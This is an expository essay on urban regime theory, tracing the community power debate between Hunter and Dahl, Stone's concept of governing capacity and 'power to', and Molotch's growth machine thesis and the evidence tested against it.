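# Urban regime theory and governing capacity after the community power studies

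## What the community power studies asked and left unanswered

Urban regime theory explains how people in a city carry out large projects and keep them going for years. American political scientists developed it in the 1980s after observing that winning an election does not by itself give a mayor the means to govern. Rebuilding a downtown, for instance, takes money, land, expertise and goodwill, and most of these belong to people outside city hall.

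A coalition is a set of people or organizations who keep cooperating even though they want partly different things. Its agenda is the set of goals it is trying to achieve. A resource is anything a member can put towards those goals, such as votes, money, legal authority, land, technical knowledge, a newspaper's backing, or standing that makes other people willing to join. An urban regime is a lasting, mostly informal arrangement through which a coalition combines the authority of public office with privately held resources.

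Urban regime theory came out of an older argument about who runs American cities. Sociologists and political scientists fought over that question for a quarter of a century or longer, according to the encyclopedia entry *Community Power Studies*. The argument was heated largely because elections seemed to be something of a ritual if a few businessmen ran the typical city.

### Atlanta and New Haven

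Floyd Hunter, a social worker, started the argument. He lost his job at an Atlanta welfare agency in 1948 after he let a speaker against segregation use a room there. He then went to graduate school in sociology and came back to find out where the city's policies originated. Hunter (1953) reported in *Community Power Structure* that a small, stable group of men settled the important policies in private. They were mainly the owners, top executives and corporate lawyers of the biggest banks, department stores and other firms. They belonged to the same clubs and sat on one another's boards.

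The sociologist G. William Domhoff retells Hunter's account of how a policy took shape in *Atlanta*. Domhoff is a partisan of Hunter's, and his subtitle is "Floyd Hunter Was Right". An idea came up among friends at lunch or at a social club. If they liked it, they tried it on other circles of businessmen, and then perhaps on one of two private discussion groups, the 49 Club and the 101 Club. They might then form a committee and speak privately with the newspaper. The sponsors often dropped an idea at this stage because they expected resistance from civic associations or the general public. The Chamber of Commerce or another civic organization proposed the policy publicly only when everything seemed firmly in place. By then only execution remained, and that fell to people lower down. Hunter described several overlapping "crowds", such as the banking crowd and the utility crowd, that took the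 lead on different matters. He did not think that one man or one clique directed the whole process, and he doubted that power in a city of Atlanta's size formed a single pyramid.

Hunter's evidence came from interviews. He collected 175 names of leaders in business, government, civic work and "society", asked 14 well-informed professionals to pick out the top people, took the 40 with the most votes, and interviewed 27 of them. Political scientists strongly objected that asking people who is powerful measures reputation, which might come from newspaper publicity or from one success. Hunter also had not studied how the city's government dealt with any particular issue.

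The quarrel left the field with three methods. Domhoff's *Power Structure Research and the Hope for Democracy* reduces them to the questions of who stands out, who sits and who wins. Hunter's reputational method ranks people by how often informed observers name them as powerful. The positional method, which the sociologist C. Wright Mills applied to the whole country in 1956, identifies groups that hold more than their share of positions of authority. The decisional method, which Hunter's critics preferred, traces particular decisions and records who made proposals, who vetoed them and who prevailed.

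Later checks suggest that the choice of method does not explain who found what, although people at the time partly believed it did. M. Kent Jennings, a political scientist from the critics' side, restudied Atlanta and published his results in 1964. His list of reputed leaders included 23 of Hunter's top 27, and most of the people on his list had real influence on at least one of the issues he examined. In a study of Dallas from the same period, all three methods gave the same answer. Reputations were therefore better evidence than the critics had allowed, though this does not prove that the men with the reputations settled everything.

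The most important decisional study was of New Haven, Connecticut. Robert Dahl's *Who Governs?* (1961) asked who governs where nearly every adult may vote but wealth, knowledge and social position are very unequally distributed. Dahl acknowledged the inequality, noting that in 1957 the fifty largest property owners, fewer than one-sixteenth of one per cent of the city's taxpayers, held nearly a third of its assessed real estate. But he denied that all the advantages still went to the same people. Before 1840, a tiny elite of old families had held the wealth, education, social standing and public offices. Manufacturers then took over the wealth. Politicians from immigrant families, whom Dahl called the "ex-plebes", took the offices because voters liked them. He called the result "dispersed inequalities", meaning that most groups lacked some advantages but few lacked all of them.

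Dahl found the same dispersal in decisions. People with influence over one kind of policy mostly had little over others, and public officials made the major explicit choices. The main project of the 1950s was the physical rebuilding of the city under Mayor Richard Lee. In Domhoff's summary of Dahl's account, the mayor and his aides devised the programs and then persuaded business, Yale University and the general public to support them. Businessmen could often block proposals that directly hurt them, but they seldom made proposals of their own. Dahl called such a system pluralist but said it was still far from political equality.

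Hunter and Dahl studied different cities, and a reader can accept much of both accounts. *Community Power Studies* describes a debate in which each side kept proving something that the other had little need to deny. The pluralists could show that no small elite controlled a place like New Haven, and their opponents could show that poorer residents had little voice in how officials and their allies governed it.

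### Issues that never come up

The political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued in 1962 that both camps had chosen approaches that predetermined their findings. They agreed with the pluralists' criticisms of Hunter and his followers, but said that power has two faces and that researchers who look only at decisions see just one. The other is the ability to keep a matter from reaching the point of decision. In a 1963 article, they called this nondecision-making, the practice of limiting actual decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's dominant values, myths, and political institutions and procedures.

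Domhoff reports that Hunter asked leading figures in Atlanta to name the two major issues before the community. Of the 26 who answered, 23 named a growth plan that a downtown business association had drawn up, nine named a plan for new highways, and no other issue got as many as five mentions. When Hunter asked Black leaders, they talked about better schools and housing. A researcher who traced every decision on the growth plan and the highways could learn who prevailed on each, but not why schools and housing were missing from the leading figures' list.

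When an issue never comes up, it is hard to tell whether someone suppressed it or the leaders simply had other things on their minds. *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) criticizes the two men for failing to separate issues that somebody covertly keeps down from issues that lose out because of a general bias in how a community's politics works. It concludes that their approach did not help empirical research. That seems harsh on the idea, which most later writers on city politics absorbed in some form, but fair about how hard it was to use.

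### What the two camps had in common

Both sides of the dispute agreed on what power is. Clarence Stone, the political scientist who did most to develop regime theory, calls their shared view the social control model. In *Urban Regimes and the Capacity to Govern*, Stone (1993) explains that on this model, A has power over B when A gets B to do what B would not otherwise have done. This "power over" is the ability to make others comply or to prevail against their resistance.

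The pluralists concluded from the definition that power in a large and varied city has to be dispersed. Control has a domain (how many people one controls), a scope (over how many of their activities) and an intensity (how much one asks of them). They argued that securing compliance takes more resources as each of these grows, so that no group has enough to control many people deeply in many matters. Hunter's side replied that the wealthy had far more resources to use. Bachrach and Baratz added that a group can prevail by keeping an issue from coming up, which leaves few traces, but this is still power over the people who would have raised it. Hunter is a partial exception, because his pages on lunches and clubs describe people working out what they could do together. *Community Power Studies* credits him with seeing that power lies in networks of relationships, though readers in both camps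 mostly took from him a claim about who dominated the city.

Dahl's camp also assumed that an elected government could carry out its decisions, and this assumption matters more for what followed. As Stone reconstructs their position, public officials can make and carry out policies as long as they remain popular, because the law gives them sufficient means. Dahl wrote of government as "the single most effective institution for coercion". If that is right, political power depends mainly on controlling government, votes are the way to win that control, and a poor group that votes in large numbers has real leverage. Stone and Whelan (2009), in *Through A Glass Darkly*, count the reliance on legal authority among several premises that Dahl left largely unexamined while he tested others.

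Stone was building a rival theory, so his summary of the pluralists warrants some care. But he identifies a real inconsistency in their position. If compliance is so hard to secure that nobody can control very much, city hall faces the same difficulty, and it is then unclear how much anyone gains by winning city hall in an election.

Mayor Lee seems to have recognized that his program depended on resources a mayor does not get by winning an election. "We've got the biggest muscles, the biggest set of muscles in New Haven," he said of the alliance behind it, in a passage that Dahl printed and that Stone and Whelan quote at length. Lee said his allies controlled wealth and industries, represented banks, headed unions, spoke for the city's intellectuals, and had built up prestige over years of charitable work. Stone later reinterpreted New Haven in similar terms, as a case of people combining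 their resources to get something done.

### Elected officials and private owners

The theories that came after the community power studies assume a setting that Stone calls a liberal political economy. In this setting, officials chosen in open and competitive elections control the institutions of government to an important degree, and people are free to press competing ideas and claims. Private owners make most, but not all, of the investment decisions. Stone takes from the political scientist Stephen Elkin the idea that this is a division of labor between officials and owners, and that somebody has to bridge it.

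A city council can zone a block for offices or condemn the buildings on it, but it cannot make a bank lend or a department store stay. Business and property owners make those decisions, along with whether to build or hire, but they cannot pass an ordinance or take a neighbor's land. A large project needs both sides, so either can stop it by doing nothing. Universities, unions, churches and charities also control resources that officials need. These conditions are less universal than they may look to an American reader. According to *Community Power Studies*, European scholars have long pointed out that business may have little reason to get involved in local politics, depending on the relationship between national and local government.

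Neither camp had a good way to explain why politicians with different electoral bases built such similar governing coalitions. After the Second World War, mayors in one city after another allied with downtown business to rebuild the center and run expressways into it. Stone and Whelan name Chicago, New Haven, Boston, Pittsburgh and St. Louis, where patronage politicians and reform-minded executives put aside old antagonisms. These are well-known cases, not a survey of cities, so they don't show how general the pattern was. But the mayors had very different voters, and in Atlanta the alliance outlasted even the change from white to Black mayors. Keith Dowding, a political scientist who reviewed the history of the regime idea, thinks its best use was to explain why these coalitions were so similar.

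An electoral coalition is the set of groups whose votes and support win public office. A governing coalition is the set of public and private actors whose continuing cooperation makes it possible to carry out an agenda. If government could do what it decided, as the pluralists assumed, the two should overlap heavily, and a mayor with new voters should bring in new partners. Hunter's account, in which the businessmen were in charge all along, predicts well enough that the partners would stay the same, but it makes the mayor's part hard to understand. Lee talked as if he had recruited his allies and was pleased with them, and Stone grants the pluralists that no group is likely to achieve comprehensive control of a city.

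There is also an economic answer. The political scientist Paul Peterson argued in 1981 that cities compete for investment, so any mayor has to court it. This probably explains much of why mayors want growth. It explains less well why they pursue growth through a standing alliance with particular local businessmen, when they could bargain with investors one project at a time, or why the voters who elected them often have little say in what the alliance does.

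## Power over others and power to accomplish goals

Stone's explanation of these standing alliances starts with the meaning of power. Hunter's and Dahl's followers had both understood power as power over others, in which A makes B comply. This kind of power requires two parties who want different things. To detect it, a researcher compares what B did with what B would have done without A.

"Power to" is the ability to accomplish goals by combining the resources of cooperating actors. People have it when they can do together what none of them could do alone, and it doesn't require anyone to give way. A mayor who condemns a building and makes the owner sell has "power over" the owner. A mayor, a bank and a builder who can put up a hospital together have "power to" build it, though they may still need to condemn somebody's land.

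### From Parsons to Stone

In the 1950s and 1960s, the sociologist Talcott Parsons objected to the idea that power is a fixed quantity, so that one person's gain must be another's loss. He defined power as the capacity to mobilize a society's resources for its collective goals, and he compared it to credit. A bank that people trust can lend more than it keeps in its vaults, and the loans pay for things that would not otherwise exist. Similarly, leaders whom people trust can commit a society to undertakings that force alone would never secure.

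The philosopher Hannah Arendt argued that power belongs to people acting as a group and lasts only while the group holds together. She saw it as the opposite of violence, which one armed person can use against many. Hanna Pitkin, a political theorist interested in how people ordinarily use political words, pointed out in 1972 that "power over" always involves another person, whereas someone may have the "power to" do something alone.

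Stone cites Parsons, Pitkin and Arendt when he introduces the social production model, his name for "power to". His version concerns a coalition, whereas Parsons wrote about whole societies and Pitkin about individuals. It is also less egalitarian than Arendt's, since the partners come together "often as unequal contributors to a shared set of purposes". The political scientist Jennifer Hochschild (2008), in *Clarence N. Stone and the Study of Urban Politics*, calls it innovative to put "power to" ahead of "power over". She also notes that Stone's view is close to that of feminist theorists who describe power as capacity or empowerment, although as far as she knows neither side had read the other.

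### Why winning an election is not enough

Stone argues that holding office alone enables people to do relatively little, especially if they want to introduce new practices. Even coercion works best where an active constituency supports it and watches whether people comply. He grants that national governments have more authority than local ones, and that European governments seem to have more than American ones. But he thinks even a strong national government needs private cooperation to change what people do outside government. His argument is more convincing about building things than about stopping them, because a council can refuse a permit with little help.

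The resources that officials lack are very unequally distributed. Dahl could call a city's inequalities dispersed partly because people without money still had votes. But votes make up for much less of that disadvantage if winning an election brings only limited means of acting. Stone quotes the Norwegian political scientist Stein Rokkan, who wrote about his own country in 1966 that "Votes count but resources decide." His remark was therefore not prompted by the particular weakness of American city governments.

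Pluralists also expected people to stick to their own line of work. Nelson Polsby, a student of Dahl's, presumed that a banker would spend his time at the bank rather than manipulating community decisions. Stone replies that a downtown banker's work involves him in city politics. The bank's loans, investments and trust holdings in the city give it a stake in redevelopment, transportation and taxes, and it has an interest in policing, race relations and the quality of the workforce. It may also hold the city's deposits and lend the city money. Skill, organization and the ability to inspire are resources too, but money has particular advantages. People can use it for almost any project, shift it from one purpose to another, and exchange it with strangers without much trust.

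Stone borrows a definition from the British political theorist Bernard Crick to describe how such people come to share in governing. Crick defines politics as conciliating different interests under one government by giving them shares of power "in proportion to their importance to the welfare and survival of the whole community". Stone observes that this rule differs greatly from one person, one vote, and that Crick never explained how to apply it. People disagree about who contributes what. The definition fits Stone's account well as a description, because those who bring more to a coalition get a larger say in it. It is more doubtful as a standard of fairness, since a group's importance depends on what the coalition is trying to do. For example, a bank matters more than a parents' association to a new office district, but perhaps less to a school.

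Stone explains the influence of the rich partly by how people form their preferences, rather than by payment and coercion alone. He assumes that people mostly respond to what is familiar, immediate and concrete. They want to get what they can without giving up much, but they also want to take part in something larger than themselves. Such people are drawn to goals that look achievable, and few of them will work for a lost cause, however worthy. A cause also becomes more feasible as more people join it. Someone who can offer money, land or expertise at the outset therefore makes one goal look more practical than its rivals, and other people adjust what they ask for.

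Stone calls these preferences fluid, meaning that they can change as people deal with one another, though not necessarily from day to day. He therefore suggests that business may lead so often because cooperation around profit is easy to arrange, and not necessarily because ordinary people have absorbed the values of businessmen.

From these premises Stone concludes that nobody can capture the power to govern at an election, because most of it does not yet exist. Somebody has to create it by assembling partners, and then maintain it. The result is governing capacity, the range of agendas a coalition can carry out with the resources it can mobilize and hold together. If the coalition cannot deliver what its members joined for, they leave. Thirty years after his book on Atlanta, Stone told Desage and Mercure-Jolette in an interview, *De quoi les villes sont-elles « capables » ?* (2020), that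 the need to match resources to an agenda was practically an iron law.

The argument also bears on whether coalitions can be stable. Suppose three groups must divide 100 dollars by majority vote, and two of them agree to take 50 each. The third can offer one of them 60 and keep 40, and whoever is then left out can make a better offer in turn, so any division can be overturned. Public choice theorists, who apply economic reasoning to politics, call this cycling, and it leads them to expect unstable coalitions. Stone answers that the example assumes a fixed sum and fixed wants. In a city, the size of the sum depends on people working together, and partners who have learned to deal with one another have a reason to stay together because they avoid having to start again with strangers. Paradoxically, people whose preferences can shift may form more lasting coalitions than people whose preferences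 are fixed.

Stone finds the same contrast in the work of the organization theorist James March, who compared models of power in 1966. In a power-depleting model, A uses up resources overcoming B's resistance, so B's will to resist limits what A can do. In a power-generating model, using power produces more of it. A coalition that completes a project has a record of success and can offer jobs and contracts, so more people want to join. B can still refuse to cooperate, but then gets no share of what the coalition produces.

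### Two accounts of New Haven

Dahl and Stone agree on most of the facts about Mayor Lee's redevelopment of New Haven, so it is a good case for comparing their theories. Dahl called rapid and comprehensive physical change in a city "a minor revolution", and he had to explain how one could happen where influence was so dispersed. He credited Lee's skill in activating the latent support of the many residents who already wanted the city to revive, and then in negotiating the particular gains and losses in his plans.

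Dahl admitted that downtown property owners benefited especially from redevelopment, but he thought citizens in general benefited too. He also thought disadvantaged groups could protect themselves by voting. Black residents of New Haven had fewer opportunities in private employment, and Dahl took their high turnout as evidence that they were pursuing their goals through politics.

Stone accepts that people wanted the city to revive, but he doubts that such a vague wish can explain a program that displaced a fifth of the city's population, suffered delays and uneven results, and met substantial opposition. To explain what kept the program going, he quotes Raymond Wolfinger, a political scientist who had worked with Dahl in New Haven. Wolfinger thought that the Church Street project, a major part of the program, depended on four advantages: the administration's technical skill, its talent for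 public relations, Lee's control of his government and party, and his alliance with businessmen and Yale. Popular demand is not on the list, although the inclusion of public relations suggests that public opinion mattered.

Each partner had a reason to take part. Lee got a visible program and a reputation as a man of action, and ambitious professionals got a chance to distinguish themselves. The work served the party's need for patronage. Downtown business and Yale could improve their surroundings. Federal money rewarded this partnership between business and government, and Stone found no similar inducement for other coalitions.

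Redevelopment was also comparatively easy to carry out. Stone writes that it "was what could be done; it was what could be coordinated." A few people controlled most of what it required, so once they agreed, it could move ahead even against significant opposition. It also produced plenty of what Stone calls small opportunities, meaning the jobs, contracts and local projects that a coalition can give to those who cooperate and withhold from others. New school buildings and housing for the elderly won the program additional support. Reforming what happened inside the schools would have offered far fewer such rewards.

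Stone better explains why New Haven's leaders chose to redevelop land and buildings when other goals also had public sympathy. Dahl's account of skill and consent would fit many other programs about as well. But Lee kept winning elections while the work went on, so consent probably mattered more than Stone's emphasis suggests. Stone mentions Kalamazoo, Michigan, where small property owners, worried about their taxes, vetoed redevelopment in a referendum.

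His evidence about preferences is also incomplete because it does not establish what Lee wanted before federal money became available. A mayor who had always wanted to revive the city by any means possible would have behaved just as Lee did once the money was available. A researcher would need to know Lee's earlier preferences to show that feasibility changed what he wanted as well as what he could get.

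### How cooperation turns into control

For the residents who had to move, the coalition's power to rebuild the city must have felt much like power over them. Stone's *Community Power Studies* makes the more general point that when some people come together around their own version of what the community needs, those they leave out may experience the result as domination.

Stone described part of the mechanism before he began using the term "power to". In *Systemic Power in Community Decision Making* (1980), he argued that some influence remains unexplained even after researchers allow for nondecisions, resources that people hold in reserve, and officials' guesses about how others will react. He called this influence systemic power and attributed it to public officials' dependence on the upper strata of society for strategically important resources. This dependence, he argued, inclines officials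 towards upper-strata interests in everything they do.

He explained its effects in terms of opportunity cost, which is what a person gives up by spending time or money on one thing instead of another. Some groups give up less than others to gain influence. For example, a developer whose investment the mayor already wants might get a hearing with one telephone call, without threatening anyone, while tenants would have to organize, raise money and miss work to get the same hearing.

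Preemptive power is the advantage a coalition has when it already occupies the position from which people organize a community's governing cooperation. It belongs to the coalition rather than to a social class. Stone developed the idea in a 1988 article that reconsidered Hunter's work on Atlanta. An established coalition can share or withhold benefits, which gives people reason to join it and not to oppose it. Opponents may defeat it on one or several issues without displacing it. Stone told Desage and Mercure-Jolette that a serious challenger has to demonstrate its own power to act by completing significant projects, pursuing a variety of goals and rewarding participants. In Atlanta in the 1970s, even a citywide league of neighborhoods and a new mayor could not do this.

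Stone wrote to Hochschild that displacing an established order takes substantial resources, allies and skills. Hochschild notes that poor residents by definition lack such resources.

Exclusion also affects what the coalition understands. Stone argues that partners teach one another about their problems, and about how much they depend on each other, as they work together. A narrow coalition therefore governs with a narrow understanding of the city. This may partly explain why New Haven's leaders displaced so many people without paying adequate attention to where they would go.

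A rival plan can fail without anyone suppressing it, because the people and money it needs are already committed elsewhere. This makes preemption hard to observe. *Community Power Studies* concedes that researchers can find this kind of power only by studying a long series of events and reasoning about what might otherwise have happened.

Domhoff thinks that Stone found the same power structure still in place in Atlanta in the 1980s, and so vindicated Hunter completely. Domhoff may be right about who was powerful, but the persistence of the same people at the top does not show whether the structure lasted because its leaders commanded everyone else or because its members kept needing one another.

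### Whether these are two kinds of power

The social theorist Steven Lukes complained in *Power: A Radical View* (1974) that Parsons and Arendt had defined power in a way that left out conflict. If power is whatever people achieve together, those who study it never need to ask who loses. Lukes was especially concerned with cases in which the powerful shape what other people want, so that those people accept their position and no conflict appears.

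Stone's argument that preferences are fluid resembles Lukes's but makes a weaker claim. Lukes has to argue that people are mistaken about their real interests, and Polsby thought that scholars who did this were imposing their own values. Stone needs to show only that people's aims respond to what seems achievable. He thinks this is true of the powerful too, since the availability of federal money shaped what Lee and his partners set out to do.

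A follower of Lukes can answer that parents lose something when they stop asking for better schools because nobody with money will support them, whether or not anyone planned it. Stone would probably agree, since Hochschild reports that he keeps "power over" as a central concept for studying inequality. Lukes moved partway towards Stone's position in the second edition of his book, where he accepted that power is an ability and that domination is only one form of it.

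Keith Dowding raises a different objection, that systemic power may not be power at all. People can get what they want because they are able to bring it about, which is power, or because it was going to happen anyway, which is luck. Some groups are repeatedly lucky because of their place in society, which Dowding calls systematic luck. If a mayor seeks investment to win re-election, downtown landowners gain without doing anything.

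This objection has some force against Stone's 1980 article, which attributes the advantage to officials' situation rather than to anything the beneficiaries do. Stone's defenders can reply that the landowners could take their money elsewhere, so officials do depend on them. The objection is weaker against preemptive power, because coalition members actively maintain their position and can deny benefits to opponents. Whether a group is powerful or lucky matters to reformers, who may try to weaken a powerful group but have to change what officials need if the group is lucky.

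The philosopher Pamela Pansardi questions the distinction between "power over" and "power to". She argues that "power to" depends on social relations as much as "power over" does, so the two phrases describe two aspects of the same facts. For instance, someone can get a bridge built only because engineers, lenders and officials will cooperate.

Peter Morriss, the philosopher who has done the most to defend the view of power as an ability, disagrees in *A response to Pamela Pansardi*. He grants that people depend on one another, but he regards this as a fact about the world that doesn't change the concept of power. He also wants a narrower definition of "power over". *Some reflections on the power to/power over debate* (2017) weighs the merits and limits of both positions and judges the exchange inconclusive.

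Regime theory is compatible with either Pansardi's or Morriss's argument. Stone holds that "power over" and "power to" often overlap, and that bargaining over control can gradually become cooperation. If Pansardi is right, researchers should expect to find both forms of power in the same coalition, as they would in New Haven. If Morriss is right, a mayor's dependence on bankers is a feature of a particular kind of society, which is how Stone treats it when he takes a liberal political economy as given.

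Morriss also separates ability, what a person could do in suitable circumstances, from ableness, what they can do in their actual circumstances. Pansardi considers this distinction redundant, but it is useful for thinking about mayors. Governing capacity is a form of ableness. A mayor with all of Lee's skill but no federal money or willing partners would still have the ability to lead a large redevelopment program but could not carry one out.

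## The growth machine: coalitions built on the exchange value of land

Stone explained how a coalition acquires the means to act, but not why so many coalitions used those means to build offices, highways and convention centers. The sociologist Harvey Molotch had already offered an answer that begins with landowners. In *The City as a Growth Machine* (1976), he argued that an American city's leading people agree that the city should grow, though they may disagree about almost anything else. A growth machine is a local coalition of landowners, businesses and officials united by an interest in more intensive land use.

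Molotch used "growth" to mean a chain of events in which new industry brings workers, the workers bring shops and wholesalers, and builders and lenders then do more business on the same land. He used population as a convenient measure of the whole chain.

### From a parcel of land to a coalition

A landowner usually has a future in mind for a parcel and gets richer if the land can earn more. The owner also has a stake in the parcels nearby, because a foul-smelling plant next door would lower the value of both. Neighbors also compete. Two shopkeepers at opposite ends of a block each want the bus stop outside their own door, and hotel owners on the north and south sides of a city each want the new convention center on their side.

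These rivals become allies when the competition moves up a level. Both groups of hotel owners would rather see the convention center in their own city than in another. Molotch describes communities as nested in this way, with blocks inside neighborhoods, neighborhoods inside cities, and cities inside regions. People have a reason to restrain themselves in local contests against rivals they expect to need in larger ones.

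The allies then turn to government, which controls much of what makes land valuable, such as roads, airports, campuses and defense contracts. They often have to press the level of government above their own, as when owners in a neighborhood press the city or a group of cities presses the state. Molotch assumes that only so much growth is available at any time, so localities compete for it. A national corporation decides for itself where to put a branch plant, but governments influence the taxes, labor costs and transportation it compares.

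Cities therefore try to offer a good "business climate", with moderate taxes, police who protect property, and as little open conflict as possible. Officials act as ambassadors to industry, and Los Angeles kept an office for this purpose under a former business executive. The public usually pays for the extra utilities and services that new development requires.

Molotch (1988), in *Strategies and Constraints of Growth Elites*, gives older examples. William Ogden came to Chicago in 1835, when it had four thousand people. He became mayor and president of several railroads, brought as many rail routes as he could through the city, and within eight years turned an $8,000 investment in land into $3 million. Houston's leaders persuaded the federal government to spend a million dollars on a canal to the Gulf of Mexico, and their city overtook Galveston as the great port of Texas.

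Molotch argued that the organized competition for growth is the essence of local government as a political force, a claim he himself called an "extreme statement." He thought that politicians often take up issues like street crime or welfare cheating to stay in office, but that the business of land brings many of them, and the money behind them, into politics. He cited a review of 39 studies of 61 communities, which found a high proportion of businessmen among local leaders whatever type of power structure the researchers had reported. This finding fits Stone's thesis almost as well as Molotch's, and a count of businessmen doesn't show what they wanted from the city.

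### Newspapers, stadiums and civic pride

Owners who compete over where growth should go need somebody to settle their quarrels, and Molotch argued that the metropolitan newspaper plays this role. A newspaper sells more copies and advertising as its city grows, and it can't easily move to another. But it hardly matters to the publisher whether new residents live on the north side or the south side. The other interests therefore treat the publisher as a statesman who can restrain the greedier developers for the sake of steady growth. In some cities, such as Chicago, the political machine did this job. Leaders of universities and utilities could play a similar role.

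This helps explain how a newspaper could campaign for both the environment and growth. The *Los Angeles Times* attacked profiteers who damaged the environment, yet it favored a supersonic airliner because of the jobs it might bring to Southern California. Molotch thought newspapers liked good planning for much the same reason, since narrow roads would eventually prevent further development.

The coalition also needs ordinary residents to feel that its success is theirs. Cities pay for parade floats and advertisements, and help professional sports teams that carry the city's name. A stadium full of people shouting for Cleveland creates a feeling that promoters can draw on when they propose a "greater Cleveland". Molotch also listed school essay contests, soapbox derbies and beauty pageants. He claimed that the growth coalition encourages local pride and directs it towards particular policies,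 not that it invents that pride.

Some rich and important people have little reason to join a growth coalition. The local manager of a national corporation may sympathize with growth, but the corporation can earn its money elsewhere, and such managers tend to play a smaller part in local affairs than the home-grown businessmen they replace. By 1988 Molotch thought the same change was making newspapers less effective at uniting local elites, because national companies were buying them up.

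### Exchange value and use value

Logan and Molotch developed the thesis into a theory of conflict over places in *Urban Fortunes* (1987, reissued 2007). Exchange value is what a place earns its owner through rent or sale, and use value is what it is worth to the people who live in it or use it. An apartment building has exchange value for its landlord, while its tenants value it for being near work, relatives and people who will watch their children. If the city grows and rents go up, the landlord gains and the tenants may have to leave. A family that owns its house has both interests, which is one reason homeowners are hard to place in the theory.

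Land differs from most other things that people sell. McLaughlin, in *Growth Machine*, summarizes Logan and Molotch's argument that nobody produces land and its supply is fixed, so its owners as a class control all of it. No two sites are quite the same. When the price rises, the owner of a downtown corner lot can't make more of them and instead tries to change what surrounds the lot.

Domhoff distinguishes between the "place entrepreneurs" at the center of a growth coalition, who want the highest rents from land and buildings, and corporations, which want profits from selling goods and services. A manufacturer can leave a city that has become too expensive, but a landowner has to make that city attractive to others. Domhoff accuses Marxist writers of missing this difference when they treat every fight over a neighborhood as a struggle between capital and labor.

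Domhoff, in *The Shortcomings of Rival Urban Theories*, also uses the distinction against Stone. He objects that if people's preferences are as fluid as Stone believes, then rents and profits must be optional for developers, and people can't be very attached to their homes. He therefore thinks that regime theory describes how coalitions hold together but doesn't explain why they form or whom they fight. The complaint is fair about motives but goes too far. A landowner's wish for a return may hardly change in a lifetime, but the choice between a hotel, a hospital and a block of apartments depends on who is willing to help, and Stone's account deals mainly with that choice.

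### The claim that growth makes jobs

Most residents own no commercial land, so a growth coalition has to give them some other reason to support it, usually jobs. Molotch answered that local growth only distributes jobs and doesn't create them. He argued that investment returns and federal monetary decisions determine how many factories and offices the country will build next year, regardless of where they end up. A city that wins a factory also attracts job seekers from elsewhere, so its unemployment rate should hardly change in the long run.

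Molotch used census figures to test whether faster-growing areas had less unemployment. In his tables, 13 of the 25 metropolitan areas that grew fastest in the 1950s had above-average unemployment in 1960. For the 1960s, the corresponding figure was 11 of 25. It was also 11 among the 25 slowest-growing areas of the 1960s, all of which lost people through migration.

Molotch also compared growth between 1960 and 1966 with unemployment in 1966 for the 14 metropolitan areas of California that had figures for both. He found a correlation of *r* = −0.17, on a scale from −1 to +1 where zero means no linear relationship. The result was not statistically significant. Growth varied from 11 to 69 per cent, but unemployment only ranged from 4.3 to 6.5 per cent. He took this narrow range as a sign that workers move to where the jobs are until differences in unemployment mostly disappear.

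These figures are evidence against the simple promise that a growing city will have less unemployment than others. If that were true, above-average unemployment should be rarer among the fastest-growing areas than among the slowest-growing ones, but in Molotch's tables for the 1960s it is equally common in both groups. The figures are weak evidence, however, that growth has no effect. The negative correlation for the Californian areas means that the faster-growing ones had slightly lower unemployment, which if anything favors the boosters. With only 14 areas, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.64 to +0.39, which includes a fairly strong relationship in the boosters' favor.

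The main difficulty is that an unemployment rate describes whoever lives in an area at the time, and a larger sample would not change that. Suppose a new plant employs a thousand people and draws a thousand job seekers from a declining town. The local rate may stay the same, although many of those people are better off. The rate also leaves out wages and doesn't distinguish earlier residents from newcomers. To learn whether growth helped the original residents, a researcher would have to follow them over time or compare their city with a similar one that narrowly failed to get the plant.

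Molotch conceded that certain industries might employ local people without attracting migrants, and that some groups might be less able to move than others. But he argued that the available evidence put the burden of proof on those who promised jobs. He wanted workers to put their effort into national movements for full employment, since no city could provide it alone.

### Peterson's defense of growth

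Paul Peterson drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same competition between cities. In *City Limits* (1981), he wrote that "Urban politics is above all the politics of land use", a view Molotch shared, but he thought that growth served the city as a whole. As Domhoff summarizes the argument, cities must provide public goods to keep residents who could move away, and development makes those goods possible, so pursuing it is rational for the whole city. Domhoff opposes Peterson's argument, but Molotch quotes Peterson himself describing development policy as the product of a "highly centralized decision-making process involving prestigious businessmen and professionals". Peterson saw little conflict in this process and approved of it. He even gave Hunter some credit for identifying the people who ran it.

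Domhoff replies that the politics of development are often contentious. Residents organize against highways and high-rises, and they vote against bonds for stadiums and convention centers. A theory of rational voters would have trouble explaining these votes if growth were plainly good for everyone. Growth-machine theory predicts them, because the people who bear a project's burdens are often not the people who collect the rent. Domhoff quotes a pluralist political scientist who said that Peterson "made the blooper of the decade" when he called developmental politics quiet and rational.

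Domhoff is right about the conflict, but its existence doesn't show who benefits from growth. The neighbors of a planned stadium may have good reasons to oppose it even if the rest of the city would gain, and a city may approve a stadium that costs it far more than it brings in. Determining who benefits requires examining how particular kinds of growth help or harm residents. In *Local Regimes*, Clark, Green and Grenell point out that scholars have tended to assume the answer. Those who study city politics mostly treat development as a benefit to a narrow downtown elite, while those who study state and smaller local governments mostly assume that it benefits whole communities.

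Molotch had some evidence that growth can cost a city money. A 1970 study for Palo Alto, California, found that the city would save money by buying its foothills at full market price instead of letting anyone build on them. A study of Santa Barbara concluded that more people would mean higher property taxes and utility bills. Both are attractive places that could expect to grow without much effort, so they are a poor guide to a city that is losing its industry. Molotch accepted that in thinly populated places newcomers can help pay for existing roads and sewers. His case against Peterson is therefore strongest where growth is already rapid, and Peterson's argument is more plausible for a declining city that can barely maintain what it has.

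### Do growth coalitions and growth controls matter?

A coalition may dominate a city's politics and still have little effect on how fast the city grows. After his book with Molotch, John Logan examined this possibility with other colleagues. *The Character and Consequences of Growth Regimes* (Logan, Whaley and Crowder 1999), first published in 1997, reviewed twenty years of research on the growth machine thesis. *Political Regimes and Suburban Growth, 1980-1990* (Logan and Crowder 2002) then tested the thesis on nearly 300 suburbs, using a survey of community leaders and data from two censuses.

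Pro-growth coalitions were by far the most common kind of regime in these suburbs, although they were less likely to dominate the wealthier and more prestigious ones. The kind of regime also affected the policies a suburb adopted. But Logan and Crowder found no evidence that regimes or their policies significantly affected changes in population, racial composition or median income over the decade.

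This finding challenges Molotch's argument that coalitions affect where growth goes. One possible reply is that an effect is hard to find in suburbs, because neighboring suburbs share a housing market and a labor market, and that a central city may have more room to act. Another is that landowners care about the value of particular sites, which a suburb's total population doesn't measure. Even so, the finding suggests that some growth coalitions take credit for growth that the regional economy would have brought anyway, which in Dowding's terms would make their members lucky rather than powerful.

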